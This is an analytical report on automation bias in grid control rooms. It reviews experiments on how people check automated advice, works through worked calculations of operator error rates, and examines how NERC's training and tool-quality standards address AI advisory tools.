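Explanations and graded alarms both seem to work better when the automated output is easy to check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites research by Lyell and colleagues suggesting that difficulty verifying an automated output may contribute to the bias. Researchers usually link automation bias to multitasking, but it has also appeared in people doing a single task.

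Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort directly, with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person looked at ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions and decided whether the figure above each table, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to find and enter the right value.

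The extra work of typing the value made people more reluctant to reject figures, whether right or wrong. They accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%). Accuracy was the same in the two groups in a statistical model that allowed for age, attitudes and other differences.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the grid, because accepting a bad switching plan and rejecting a good one have very different consequences. Accepting a plan may take a few clicks, while rejecting it means finding another and perhaps explaining the decision to a supervisor. If operators respond as these participants did, this difference in effort will lead them to accept more bad plans, and the benefit of fewer needless rejections will not make up for the harm. A designer could reduce the difference by placing the relevant meter readings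 beside the recommendation and offering a ready alternative. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that grid control room tools are poorly linked, so operators have to view each tool's output separately and draw their own conclusions.

Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. Marking a figure as doubtful helps little if the person checking it does not know what the right one would look like, so training and displays depend on each other.

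In a survey a week earlier, some participants had expressed scepticism of AI. They were also more accurate than those who favoured it, because they let fewer errors through. Two operators on the same shift may therefore perform differently with the same display. However, only 1,230 of the participants had taken the survey, and sceptical people may have other traits that make them careful.

Starting with three wrong figures in a row had no effect on how people treated the other seven. The Berlin students, by contrast, checked more carefully after the aid failed early. This may be because a wrong diagnosis leaves the simulated system broken, while a mistake in a table has no visible consequence, so participants who missed the early errors would have learned nothing from them. Paid online workers are also very different from certified system operators, and their mistakes harmed nobody.

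### What a display is worth in the base case

The base case puts these effects together. Suppose a display flags 100 of the 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and those 100 contain 35 of the 50 errors. The catch rate stays at 80%, but the operator now checks everything the display flags and, trusting the rest more, only 30% of the other 900:

35 × (1 − 0.8) + 15 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 7 + 11.4 = 18.4

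Wrong actions fall from 26 to 18.4, and checks fall from 600 to 370. Training that raised the share of checked recommendations to 80% left about as many wrong actions but required 800 checks. If the operator had spread 370 checks evenly over all the recommendations, about 35 wrong actions would have remained.

A display that discriminates poorly makes things worse. If the 100 flagged recommendations contain only 10 of the errors, the same behaviour leaves 32.4 wrong actions:

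10 × (1 − 0.8) + 40 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 2 + 30.4 = 32.4

Even this display catches twice as many errors as flagging at random, which would catch about five. The harm comes from the operator relaxing about the other 900, as the table shows.

| Errors among the 100 flagged | Share of the other 900 checked | Total checks | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | – | 600 | 26 |
| 35 | 60% | 640 | 14.8 |
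| 35 | 30% | 370 | 18.4 |
| 35 | None | 100 | 22 |
| 10 | 60% | 640 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 30% | 370 | 32.4 |
| 10 | None | 100 | 42 |

An operator who kept checking 60% of the unflagged recommendations would benefit from either display, but operators can't be counted on to do that. The students with graded alarms acted on almost none of the yellow ones, even though they knew 18% were real. In the base case, unflagged recommendations are wrong even less often, fewer than 2% of the time with the good display and about 4% with the poor one.

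The calculation holds the catch rate at 80%, though the true rate could be higher or lower. Operators who know that a flagged recommendation has a one-in-three chance of being wrong may read the data more attentively. But if the errors are of the kind that only 31% of Beck and colleagues' participants caught, the good display reduces wrong actions only from about 41 to about 38. Operators might also reject flagged advice without checking it, and so lose the 65 flagged recommendations that are right.

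For an operator who relaxes to 30%, the break-even point is about 22 errors among the 100 flagged recommendations, or 43% of all errors. A utility can test whether its tool passes before any operator sees the display by running the confidence calculation in the background, recording which recommendations turn out wrong, and counting how many of those the display would have flagged. If it would have flagged 35 of 50 recorded errors, the result would be convincing, because the margin of error would put the true share between roughly 57% and 83%. But a tool that makes five serious errors a year would need ten years to produce 50, and the grid would have changed by then. The utility would instead have to replay past days or stage bad forecasts in a simulator, and the result would depend on how well it guessed the ways the tool will fail.

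## What experiments show about required independent checks

A required check, unlike a confidence display, does not let the operator choose whether to check the advice. A utility can make the operator commit to a judgement before seeing the advice, have a second person review the advice, or test it with a separate tool or data source.

### One recommendation, checked in different ways

Suppose that at 7 p.m. a day-ahead tool recommends opening a busbar coupler from 1 to 4 p.m. tomorrow, because solar power is forecast to push a nearby line to 108% of its limit. The times below are rough assumptions.

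If the operator has to decide first, the software hides its plan until the operator has studied the forecast, noted which lines look likely to overload and written down a remedy, such as opening a different coupler. Planning from scratch might take 10 to 15 minutes, and comparing the two plans might take a few more.

A colleague who reviews the plan would ask whether the switch relieves the line and whether it leaves any town dependent on a single connection. The review might take 5 to 10 minutes, plus the wait until the colleague is free.

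The third option is a power-flow study, which calculates the flow on every line for a given pattern of generation, demand and switching. The operator opens the coupler in the model, recalculates the afternoon's flows and runs a contingency analysis on them. The calculations may take only seconds or minutes, but setting up the case and reading the results could take another 5 to 10 minutes unless software does both.

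### Deciding before seeing the advice

"Cognitive forcing" measures interrupt quick acceptance of advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. One group chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these groups also saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure.

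When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs chose its wrong ingredient 48% of the time, against 64% in the comparison groups. They found the right one 27% of the time, against 8%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors. These figures pool the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly, so making people decide first may work no better than making them wait 30 seconds.

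Overall accuracy at finding the ingredient barely changed (57% with forcing, 56% without). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, accuracy on the others must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing made people rely less on the AI's correct predictions. If the same rates applied to 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, forcing would prevent about 10 errors and cause about 48. It would then be worthwhile only if following bad advice were roughly five times as harmful as rejecting good advice. That is quite possible for switching plans, but the estimate is shaky because it comes from rounded averages.

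People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who liked and trusted their system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. A utility can require operators to use a design they dislike, but those who resent the extra step can type in the same plan every evening. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and worsen performance.

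Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of forcing depended on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people high on this measure got both choices right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. People low on it did so 6% and 3% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier task of picking the ingredient to remove, so the benefit was less unequal than the figures for both choices suggest.

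Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in that study, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that a check triggered only by disagreement can miss errors the person and the AI share. Their 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one version, they answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from when the AI's answer appeared beside the photographs. When the AI wrongly disagreed, they kept their own correct answer about 84% of the time. But in about 26%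 of the AI's errors, they had already made the same mistake, so they got no warning. Including those cases, they agreed with a wrong AI in 2.8% of all decisions, against 2.1% when they saw its answer from the start.

The same thing could easily happen on the grid. An operator who plans from the same faulty wind forecast as the tool will often reach the same bad plan, and the match will look like confirmation.

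Doctors did much better in a simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight intensive care doctors examined a mannequin, its monitor and its chart, and chose doses of two treatments for sepsis before seeing a dose they believed came from an AI. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They looked at the monitor and chart no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, which suggests they were comparing the advice with the judgement they had already formed.

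Every doctor decided first, so the study cannot show how much that step contributed. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and the researchers had told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients. The doctors' vigilance also led them to stop 29% of the safe recommendations. At those rates, an operator facing the base case's 1,000 recommendations would stop about 42 of the 50 wrong ones and about 275 of the 950 right ones.

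Deciding first might also reduce omission errors, which few other checks do. Before opening the tool each evening, the operator could list the lines that look likely to overload, then investigate any that the tool does not flag. However, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), who studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that readers who have such a tool may start to demand stronger signs of cancer before acting without a prompt. Recording a provisional decision first would not necessarily correct that, and the extra step could add to time pressure. A grid operator might similarly leave a borderline case off the list, assuming the tool would catch it.

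### When a colleague checks

Two people who each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a hundred if neither affected the other. But people often put less effort into a task they share, which psychologists call social loafing.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, studied cross-checking in a simulated chemical plant control room. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, calculated orders for chemicals and changed coolant while an automated system reported on the state of reaction chambers. They could check each of its 144 reports by opening two readings. Half worked alone, while the other half believed that the person at the next desk was checking the same reports and that only the team's result would count.

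People working alone fully checked an average of 112 reports, and those with a partner checked 85 each. Together, the two partners covered an average of 125. Two people checking independently, each as often as a person alone, would have covered about 137. Pairs did not cover significantly more reports than people working alone, although a study of this size could have missed a modest benefit. People with a partner checked slightly less over the 48 minutes, while those working alone checked slightly more.

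The automation never failed in that experiment, so the result shows how much effort people made, not how many errors they caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that included failures. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together found no more than one person did. When people expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs outperformed individuals. This finding is the most useful for a control room because supervisors can give individual feedback without buying software.

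In a control room, one person is likely to propose a plan and another to approve it. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes earlier work by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first rarely made mistakes, the second checked less over time and missed more defects than someone checking alone.

The same article tests whether people treat a machine's work in the same way. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five. Students following the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, and students working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time and uncovered about the same area of each board. The students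 following the robot therefore seem to have looked without taking in what they saw, like some of the students with Manzey's diagnostic aid.

The evidence that people loaf when working with machines is weaker than the evidence that they loaf when working with other people. The difference of about one defect would not reach the usual threshold of significance on a two-sided test. An earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags alongside a robot found no loss of performance, and *Idle Minds* reports that the effect of AI teammates on loafing varies.

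When the first checker does the job well, the second is also encouraged to be careless, because there are fewer errors left to find. In the base case, 5% of the recommendations that reach the operator are wrong, but fewer than 3% of those that reach the second checker are. Watson and Sides observe in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person and independent checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

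### When software does the checking

If software automatically runs the same power-flow study on every plan and blocks any that overloads a line, the check doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The case for this kind of check rests more on engineering logic than on trials with operators. A full study, like TenneT's recalculation of the GridOptions plans, catches errors caused by a fast approximation but not those caused by a wrong input.

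If the study used to check a plan relies on the same faulty network model as the tool that proposed it, the bad plan will pass. Testing the model requires evidence from outside it, such as a meter reading or a call to the crew working on a line. A second wind forecast would help only if it came from a different weather model, because two programs that use the same weather data will often be wrong at the same time.

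The operator can also carry out a plan in steps. If the study predicts that opening a coupler will cut the flow on a line from 500 to 420 megawatts, and the meter still shows 490, the operator can stop before the next switch. This check takes a minute or two and uses measurements from the grid itself, but it comes too late if the first switch is the dangerous one.

People can defer to a checking tool as readily as to the tool it checks. An operator who sees "study passed" beside every plan has one more reason not to check the plans, but that result justifies relaxing only about the errors the study can detect.

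### What makes a check independent

The experiments point to different data, no sight of the first result and a recorded outcome.

Different data matter because people and software that work from the same information tend to make the same mistakes. A second operator reading the same screen adds little, as did the second crew member in Skitka's cockpit simulation. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show the limits of having people and AI judge separately when they use the same information. They recombined more than 41,000 past decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes to simulate a person and an AI judging each case separately, with a second person settling any disagreement. Averaged over ten datasets, this arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

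When the AI was wrong, however, majority voting was about 12 points less accurate. The AI's answer counts as one of three votes, so both people have to be right to overrule it. They also tended to find the same cases hard. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the second agreed with the first only 47% of the time. Majority voting worked well on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people who receive correct advice often reject it. A better rule for a switching plan that could black out a city is to let any one checker stop it.

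Hiding the first result protects the second person's judgement. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calls an inspection blinded when the second inspector cannot see the first inspector's marks. In a control room, the reviewer could receive the forecast and the proposed switch but not the tool's predicted flows or the first operator's opinion.

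The record of a check should show that someone did the work. A ticked box doesn't show this, and a log of opened screens is little better. A reviewer could instead write down the expected flow on the affected line before seeing the tool's figure. That number is hard to make up, and supervisors can later compare it with the meter reading and give each person feedback. Utilities could also ask operators to justify their decisions, since Alberdi and colleagues list accountability among the possible influences on automation bias that researchers have studied.

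### A second checker in the base case

In the base case, one operator leaves 26 wrong actions. If a second checker is equally good and fully independent, and either person can stop a plan, the wrong actions fall to about 13.5:

50 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8)² = 13.5

The table shows what happens when the second check falls short of that, or when software does part of the work.

| Second check | Wrong actions |
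|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| Colleague, equally good and fully independent | 13.5 |
| Colleague, equally good, but 15 of the 50 errors do not show in the data both people use | 18.5 |
| Colleague, but both people check a quarter less because they share the job | 20.5 |
| Colleague who checks only 20% of recommendations | 21.8 |
| Colleague who repeats the first operator's reading of the screen | 26 |
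| Automatic power-flow study that stops 25 of the 50 errors | 13 |

The fourth row uses the drop in checking that Cymek, Jahn and Manzey found, and the second person still prevents five or six wrong actions despite this loafing. The figure of 25 errors for the power-flow study is an assumption, and the result also depends on the operator continuing to check carefully. If the operator cut checking from 60% to 30% after seeing that the study had passed a plan, 19 wrong actions would remain.

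The rule for settling disagreements makes a large difference. If both people had to object before a plan was dropped, as they would if the tool had a vote and the majority decided, wrong actions would rise to about 38, more than with one operator. If either person could stop a plan, and each mistakenly rejected 5% of the good recommendations they checked, the number of good plans lost would rise from about 28 to 56.

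A fully independent colleague would make 600 more checks, or 48 for each wrong action prevented. At ten minutes each, the 600 checks would take 100 hours. Staff would have time to check a few plans each evening this way, but not every recommendation during a storm. A utility could reserve the second review for plans that could cut off customers, or for recommendations that a good confidence display marks as doubtful.

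### Which decisions leave time

The periods in the table are approximate, since they depend on the equipment and the weather.

| Decision | Time available | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching plan for tomorrow | Hours | Operator's own plan first, colleague's review, power-flow study |
| Extra reserve for this evening | An hour or more | Operator's own estimate first, a forecast from different weather data |
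| Switching to prevent an overload if another line fails | Perhaps 10 to 30 minutes | Automatic power-flow study, colleague if one is free |
| Relieving a line that is already badly overloaded | Minutes | Automatic study if it takes seconds, meter reading after each step |
| Cutting off customers to stop a falling frequency | Seconds to minutes | None beyond a glance at a second frequency reading |

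Festor and colleagues allowed about seven minutes per patient and put the doctors under no time pressure, so their results apply best to the top rows. In the lower rows, the check itself becomes a hazard. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground, and if it can stand the load for 15 minutes, a ten-minute review leaves five minutes to act. Operators who have to complete a form in that time will either lose time or fill it in without thinking, and they can then start filling it in without thinking on quiet evenings too, when they have time for a real check.

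For fast decisions, engineers can do the check days ahead by working out switching plans for the most likely failures, running the power-flow studies and having a colleague review them. When a line fails, the operator only has to confirm that the grid still matches the plan's assumptions, such as which lines are in service and roughly how much power the wind farms are producing. A recommendation the tool generates on the spot has had no such review, so under time pressure the prepared plan is usually the safer choice if both would relieve the overload.

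## What North American grid rules and utilities rely on

NERC's mandatory standards set the minimum in North America. A utility can require a second check or ask for a better display without waiting for a regulator, but it has good reason to spend first on what auditors will look for. If the standards require a lot of training and little of the software, operators may have to make up for tools that do not show a confidence level or the reasons for it.

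### How to recognise training that makes up for a tool

Every utility trains its operators, so having a course doesn't show that a utility uses training to make up for an opaque tool. It does so when the people responsible know what the tool leaves out, name training as the protection, and set no requirements for the tool. For example, a utility may know that its screens omit the uncertainty its forecasting program calculates, yet teach operators about typical forecast errors and never ask the vendor to display the figure. The same course would not be a substitute if the vendor were adding the figure to the screen.

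Rules that cover training courses in detail but software only briefly can have the same effect, even if no one intends it. Whether the effect is intended matters more for assigning blame than for the grid's operation, because the operator sees the same screen either way.

### What operators must learn

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2) applies mainly to reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities, which keep generation matched to demand within their areas. Each must list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability at its own company, write training materials for them and deliver the training. It must review the list and the training programme every calendar year.

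The organisation also has to verify, at least once, that each system operator can perform all their assigned tasks. When it adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that operators can perform it. Companies that control equipment subject to grid limits whose breach could cause cascading outages must also provide emergency training on a simulator.

The standard sets no requirements for software, so its effect on a new advisory tool depends on how the utility words its task list. If the listed task is "relieve an overloaded line", the utility could argue that a new switching tool leaves the task unchanged. If it is "evaluate switching recommendations", the utility's six months to verify operators' ability begin. A tool that makes one recommendation each evening would make about 180 in that time. At the base case's invented error rate, nine of them would be wrong, and an operator who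 behaved as in the base case would carry out about five of those before the deadline.

The simulator has to replicate the behaviour of the grid, but not advisory software. A utility can therefore comply with exercises that never include such software, let alone show it giving bad advice. Staged failures did more than warnings in the Berlin experiments, so the rule does not require the most promising kind of practice.

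Auditors checking compliance with PER-005-2 can ask for the names of the people trained, the course titles and dates, and evidence that the company verified each operator's ability, such as a supervisor's check sheet or test results. A company may test whether its operators catch wrong automated advice, but it can pass the audit without doing so. The standard is therefore a weak protection against automation bias. This is not evidence that NERC uses training to excuse opaque tools, because PER-005-2 does not present training as the answer to them, and a training standard would be an odd place to regulate displays.

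### What the rules ask of the tools

The duty to assess the grid every 30 minutes comes from a different standard, TOP-001 for transmission operators, with a matching rule for reliability coordinators. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2016), which asked FERC to approve two further standards, defines a real-time assessment as the use of real-time data to evaluate the grid's current condition and its condition after the next potential failure. The utility chooses the programs that do this and can buy the assessment from another company.

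The two further standards, TOP-010 and IRO-018, concern the quality of the information. TOP-010 covers transmission operators and balancing authorities, and IRO-018 covers reliability coordinators. Under NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, the full text of IRO-018, a reliability coordinator needs a written process for the quality of its real-time data and another for the quality of the analysis in its assessments. Each process has to include:

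- criteria for judging quality;
- a way of indicating that quality;
- actions to take when poor quality affects the assessment.

In its petition, NERC gave examples of what would satisfy these requirements. A reading might count as suspect if it falls outside a set range, has not updated within a set time, or was entered by hand to replace the meter's value. A colour code or flag on the screen could mark it. A company might judge its analysis by how closely the program's solution balances, how well the results agree with real-time data, or how many of the possible contingencies the program analysed.

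Both standards also require an alarm process monitor, which tells operators when the software that raises alarms has failed. NERC's guidance says that a stall in the alarm software should not bring down the monitor. This makes the monitor an independent check in the strict sense, and it helps prevent omission errors, which Skitka's lesson did not reduce. An operator who knows that the alarms have stopped will not mistake a quiet screen for a healthy grid. However, the monitor will not report a problem if the alarm software is running normally but holds the wrong limit for a line.

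These rules cover software as well as training, but they treat the two duties unequally. NERC gives each requirement a risk rating, which is one factor in setting penalties, and specifies how long a company must keep its evidence of compliance.

| Duty | Risk rating | Evidence kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that operators can perform their tasks (PER-005) | High | Three years or since the last audit, whichever is longer |
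| Indicate the quality of real-time data (IRO-018) | High | The current calendar year and the one before |
| Indicate the quality of the analysis (IRO-018) | Medium | 30 days |
| Warn operators that alarm software has failed (IRO-018) | Medium | The current calendar year and the one before |

Operator logs and voice recordings are an exception in the second and fourth rows, where a company has to keep them for only 90 days. Thirty days of evidence about the analysis covers 1,440 half-hourly assessments, which is enough to show that the process is running. But if the process fails once every few months, an auditor who arrives later may find no record of the failure, even though the company still has three years of course attendance records.

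NERC proposed a medium rating for every requirement in the two standards. A medium rating means that a violation is unlikely to lead to cascading failures. FERC ordered NERC to raise the rating for data quality in IRO-018 to high and left the other two requirements at medium. NERC had argued that the requirements were not directly connected to the findings on the 2003 blackout. That argument is hard to accept for the alarm monitor, since failed alarm software was part of how that blackout began.

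### Whether the rules reach a machine-learning tool

None of these requirements mentions machine learning. The NERC team that drafted the two quality standards deliberately made them technology-neutral, so whether they apply depends on how a utility uses a tool. If a program contributes to the real-time assessment, the utility has to judge and indicate the quality of the program's analysis, whether engineers wrote its equations or a neural network learned them. The table applies the standards' wording to some likely tools. The answers are an interpretation of the text, not rulings by NERC.

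| Tool | Does the duty to indicate analysis quality apply? |
|---|---|
| Conventional real-time contingency analysis | Yes, NERC names it as an example |
| Neural network that estimates flows for the real-time assessment | Yes, as one of the "other studies" NERC allows for |
| Switching tool that plans for tomorrow | No, because it does not assess the grid in real time |
| Tool that recommends a switch for an overload happening now | Probably not, because it proposes a remedy and the assessment is a separate step |
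| Wind forecast that a balancing authority uses to set reserves | No, because this duty does not apply to balancing authorities |

The last row shows the least obvious gap. TOP-010 requires balancing authorities to address the quality of their data and to have an alarm monitor, but its requirement on the quality of analysis covers only transmission operators. Yet balancing authorities are the organisations whose decisions depend most directly on forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. A balancing authority can comply while showing its operators tonight's wind forecast as a single line with no uncertainty band.

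Even where the duty applies, it requires less information than pilots got from the confidence displays that helped them with icing. For example, a utility might use a neural network to check 500 possible failures every half hour because the full calculation is too slow. To comply, it might rerun 20 of the 500 in full each time and turn an indicator green if the results agree. If the network got 499 right but missed the one that would overload a line, the sample would include that failure only 4% of the time, so the indicator would nearly always be green. The operator would learn that the run was accurate overall, but would have no warning about the failure the network missed.

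The rules address whether an analysis as a whole is good enough to use, which makes sense for a program that either solves its equations or fails to. But they do not require a learned model to indicate which of its answers are doubtful.

### From the 2003 blackout to the rules on tools

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, did not know that their alarm software had failed, and they received no alarms when lines went out of service. The blackout that followed cut off more than 61,800 megawatts of demand in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The joint US–Canadian investigation recommended that NERC "evaluate and adopt better real-time tools" and noted that earlier blackouts had exposed some of the same weaknesses.

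NERC set up a task force on tools in 2004. NERC's reliability standards became mandatory in 2007, when FERC approved 83 of them in a single order. One was a training standard, PER-002-0, which according to FERC required transmission operators and balancing authorities to set training objectives, plan initial and continuing training, and keep records. The order thus made training mandatory, but for operators' tools it only told NERC to write requirements for minimum capabilities.

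In 2008 the task force recommended making five kinds of tool mandatory: alarms, telemetry, contingency analysis, the program that works out how the network is connected, and the program that estimates its present state from meter readings. It also recommended that NERC set a minimum availability for alarm tools. A project to turn these recommendations into standards started in 2009, but NERC paused it in early 2011 to prioritize other work, including revisions to the main operating standards. That September, the loss of a single 500-kilovolt line set off a blackout that affected 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico's Baja California. The investigators again recommended that companies make sure their real-time tools were adequate and working.

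Training rules moved faster. FERC approved a stricter standard in November 2010. It required utilities to verify each operator's ability to perform tasks and to give every operator emergency training, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham's *FERC Issues Order approving PER Personnel Performance, Training and Qualifications* (2010). The current version followed in June 2014 and extended training to support staff and to some employees of transmission owners and generator operators (FERC, *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard*, 2014).

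| Year | Training | Tool quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | First mandatory standard | FERC orders minimum capabilities |
| 2008 | – | Task force recommends mandatory tools |
| 2010 | FERC approves a stricter standard | Project under way |
| 2011 | – | NERC pauses the project |
| 2014 | FERC approves the current standard | – |
| 2015 | – | NERC resumes the project |
| 2016 | Current standard takes effect (July) | FERC approves TOP-010 and IRO-018 (September) |
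| 2018 | – | TOP-010 and IRO-018 take effect (April) |

The 2016 and 2018 effective dates follow from the waiting periods in the standards, which are 24 months for training and 18 months for tools. The rule that operators must be told when an alarm system fails took effect almost 15 years after the blackout and about 11 years after the first training rule.

That long gap gives the charge some support. NERC acknowledged in 2016 that its standards did not explicitly cover whether real-time tools were adequate and working. For more than a decade, the regulators knew about a gap in the tools and had binding rules on training, but no binding rules that filled the gap. The hazard was not rare. Utilities reported 521 energy management system events between October 2013 and April 2019, and most of them probably happened before the new rules applied, since those rules covered only the last year of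 the period.

The record does not show that anyone chose training as a substitute for tool standards. FERC asked for both in the same order. The project that NERC put ahead of the tool standards dealt with monitoring and assessing the grid, which also affects what operators know. A simpler explanation for the delay is that a training rule is easier to write, because it can require a company to run a programme and keep records, while a rule on tools has to define adequate software for companies with very different control rooms. Some utilities may also have installed alarm monitors long before they were required to.

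NERC eventually required software that tells operators when their alarms have stopped working, rather than relying only on training them to notice.

### NERC's white paper on machine learning

In November 2024, NERC published a nonbinding white paper on the use of AI and machine learning in real-time system operations. In it, NERC asks for tools that show confidence intervals, warn when conditions are out of range and explain their output.

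All of these fit the evidence reasonably well, though explanations have the weakest support. An out-of-range warning is useful alongside a confidence score because the score can stay high when the grid no longer resembles the training data, while a separate test could still detect the unfamiliar power flows.

The paper closes by recommending human performance programmes and three kinds of training. A human performance programme tries to reduce mistakes by changing how people work, for instance by having them check their own steps or ask a colleague to verify one, so it is broader than a course. The recommendations do not repeat the request for confidence intervals, out-of-range warnings or explanations.

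A busy manager is more likely to act on a list of recommendations than on a paragraph in the middle of a technical discussion. A manager who acted only on the list here would have a training plan but no questions for the vendor. That manager would have skipped the warning devices that NERC describes and chosen training, which is in the lowest group in the Department of Defense's order of controls.

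The white paper thus comes close to meeting the test, because NERC knew what tools ought to show but recommended training and required nothing of the tools. In NERC's defense, a white paper cannot require anything, and this one did describe the missing features, which a utility can write into a contract. The recommendations seem more like an incomplete use of NERC's analysis than a decision to let training make up for poor displays. But a utility that follows only the recommendations would still be relying on training to make up for those displays.

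NERC also surveyed the industry and received 47 responses. About 25 respondents (53%) agreed that they would know when a tool gives a bad answer. If the 47 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 39% and 67%, so the survey does not show that a majority of the industry agrees.

People's beliefs about their own vigilance are also poor evidence of it. Manzey's trained students would presumably have said beforehand that they would notice a wrong diagnosis, but 18 of the 42 who used an aid followed an incorrect one.

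I would put more weight on the rest of the responses. Nearly half did not agree that they would recognise a bad answer, and in this industry that recognition is often the last protection. A utility could easily test whether the confident half is right by showing each operator 20 past recommendations, five of them known to be wrong, and counting how many of the five the operator rejects. Counting the good recommendations rejected as well would show whether the operator can tell good from bad or is just suspicious of all of them.

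### What grid operators and their advisers say about their own tools

Grid operators and grid software developers tend to describe the problem with opaque tools as too little trust. ERCOT observes that power system experts hesitate to rely on machine-learning recommendations when they cannot see how a model works, especially where reliability is crucial. Its remedy is to change the tool by using "explainable" AI, a set of methods for showing why a model produced a result.

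SHAP, one explanation method, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. For a forecast of unusually high demand, it might attribute most of the excess to the afternoon temperature, which an operator can check against a thermometer. A counterfactual explanation shows what change in the inputs would have changed the output. For a switching plan, it might show that the plan stops working if coastal wind output falls below 250 megawatts, so the operator would know which meter to watch. Both examples are invented, but they illustrate the kind of explanation that makes advice quicker to check.

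ERCOT's stated aims for these methods include letting people verify a model's results as well as building trust. It is more cautious about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It notes that they lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to the physics of the grid, but sees promise in them as supporting tools under governance rules and expert oversight. That oversight depends on the experts' ability to spot mistakes in fluent text.

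PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, has published less that bears on the question. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which draws on the company's experiments, warns that AI's potential will take time to realise and identifies five core needs a company must address to deploy AI and sustain it long term.

The U.S. Department of Energy funds some of the research on these tools. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), an article about the laboratory's work, names confidence in the technology as the biggest obstacle to adoption. It describes a test of a machine-learning program trained on real data from the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers roughly the eastern half of the continent. The program was 85% reliable, and the article calls this its "confidence score", which confuses the program's average accuracy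 with its confidence in a particular output.

The more useful finding is that, on average, a second score, which the researchers derived from human experts' judgement of the data, predicted behaviour of the program that the program's own score could not predict alone. So people who know the grid had information about when the program would fail that the program lacked. This supports the case for knowledgeable operators and suggests a better display, because developers could build the experts' judgement into the figure on the screen. The laboratory calls for more research on clear roles for people and on interfaces, so that operators have confidence in what the algorithms recommend.

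Emphasizing distrust has a drawback. If a project's managers measure success by acceptance, as Swissgrid did with its Optimizer, a display that makes operators more likely to accept both good and bad advice will count as a success but leave the grid less safe.

In its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024, NERC also suggested that AI could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, which would appeal to an industry competing for skilled workers. However, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more often than very experienced ones. A control room that replaced senior operators with juniors and a good tool would probably do well on ordinary days but be less likely to catch the tool's mistakes.

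The comments focus on benefits, though NERC wrote that it was committed to monitoring the risks. Its examples were rising demand for electricity and the need for stronger cybersecurity, and did not include operators following wrong advice. NERC called its views preliminary, which seems accurate, since its list of possible uses cites a 2016 slide presentation and a footnote says that NERC reviewed some AI-generated information. Seven months later, the white paper covered confidence intervals and out-of-range warnings, so NERC's thinking had developed considerably.

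### What a rule on utilities can reach

NERC has a strong defence against the charge that it neglects tools. The Federal Power Act gives it authority over the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, but not over companies that only sell software to utilities. NERC can tell a utility to train its staff, but it cannot tell a vendor to add an uncertainty band to a screen, and many utilities cannot easily change the screens they have bought. On this account, NERC's recommendations focus on training because that is what its audience controls.

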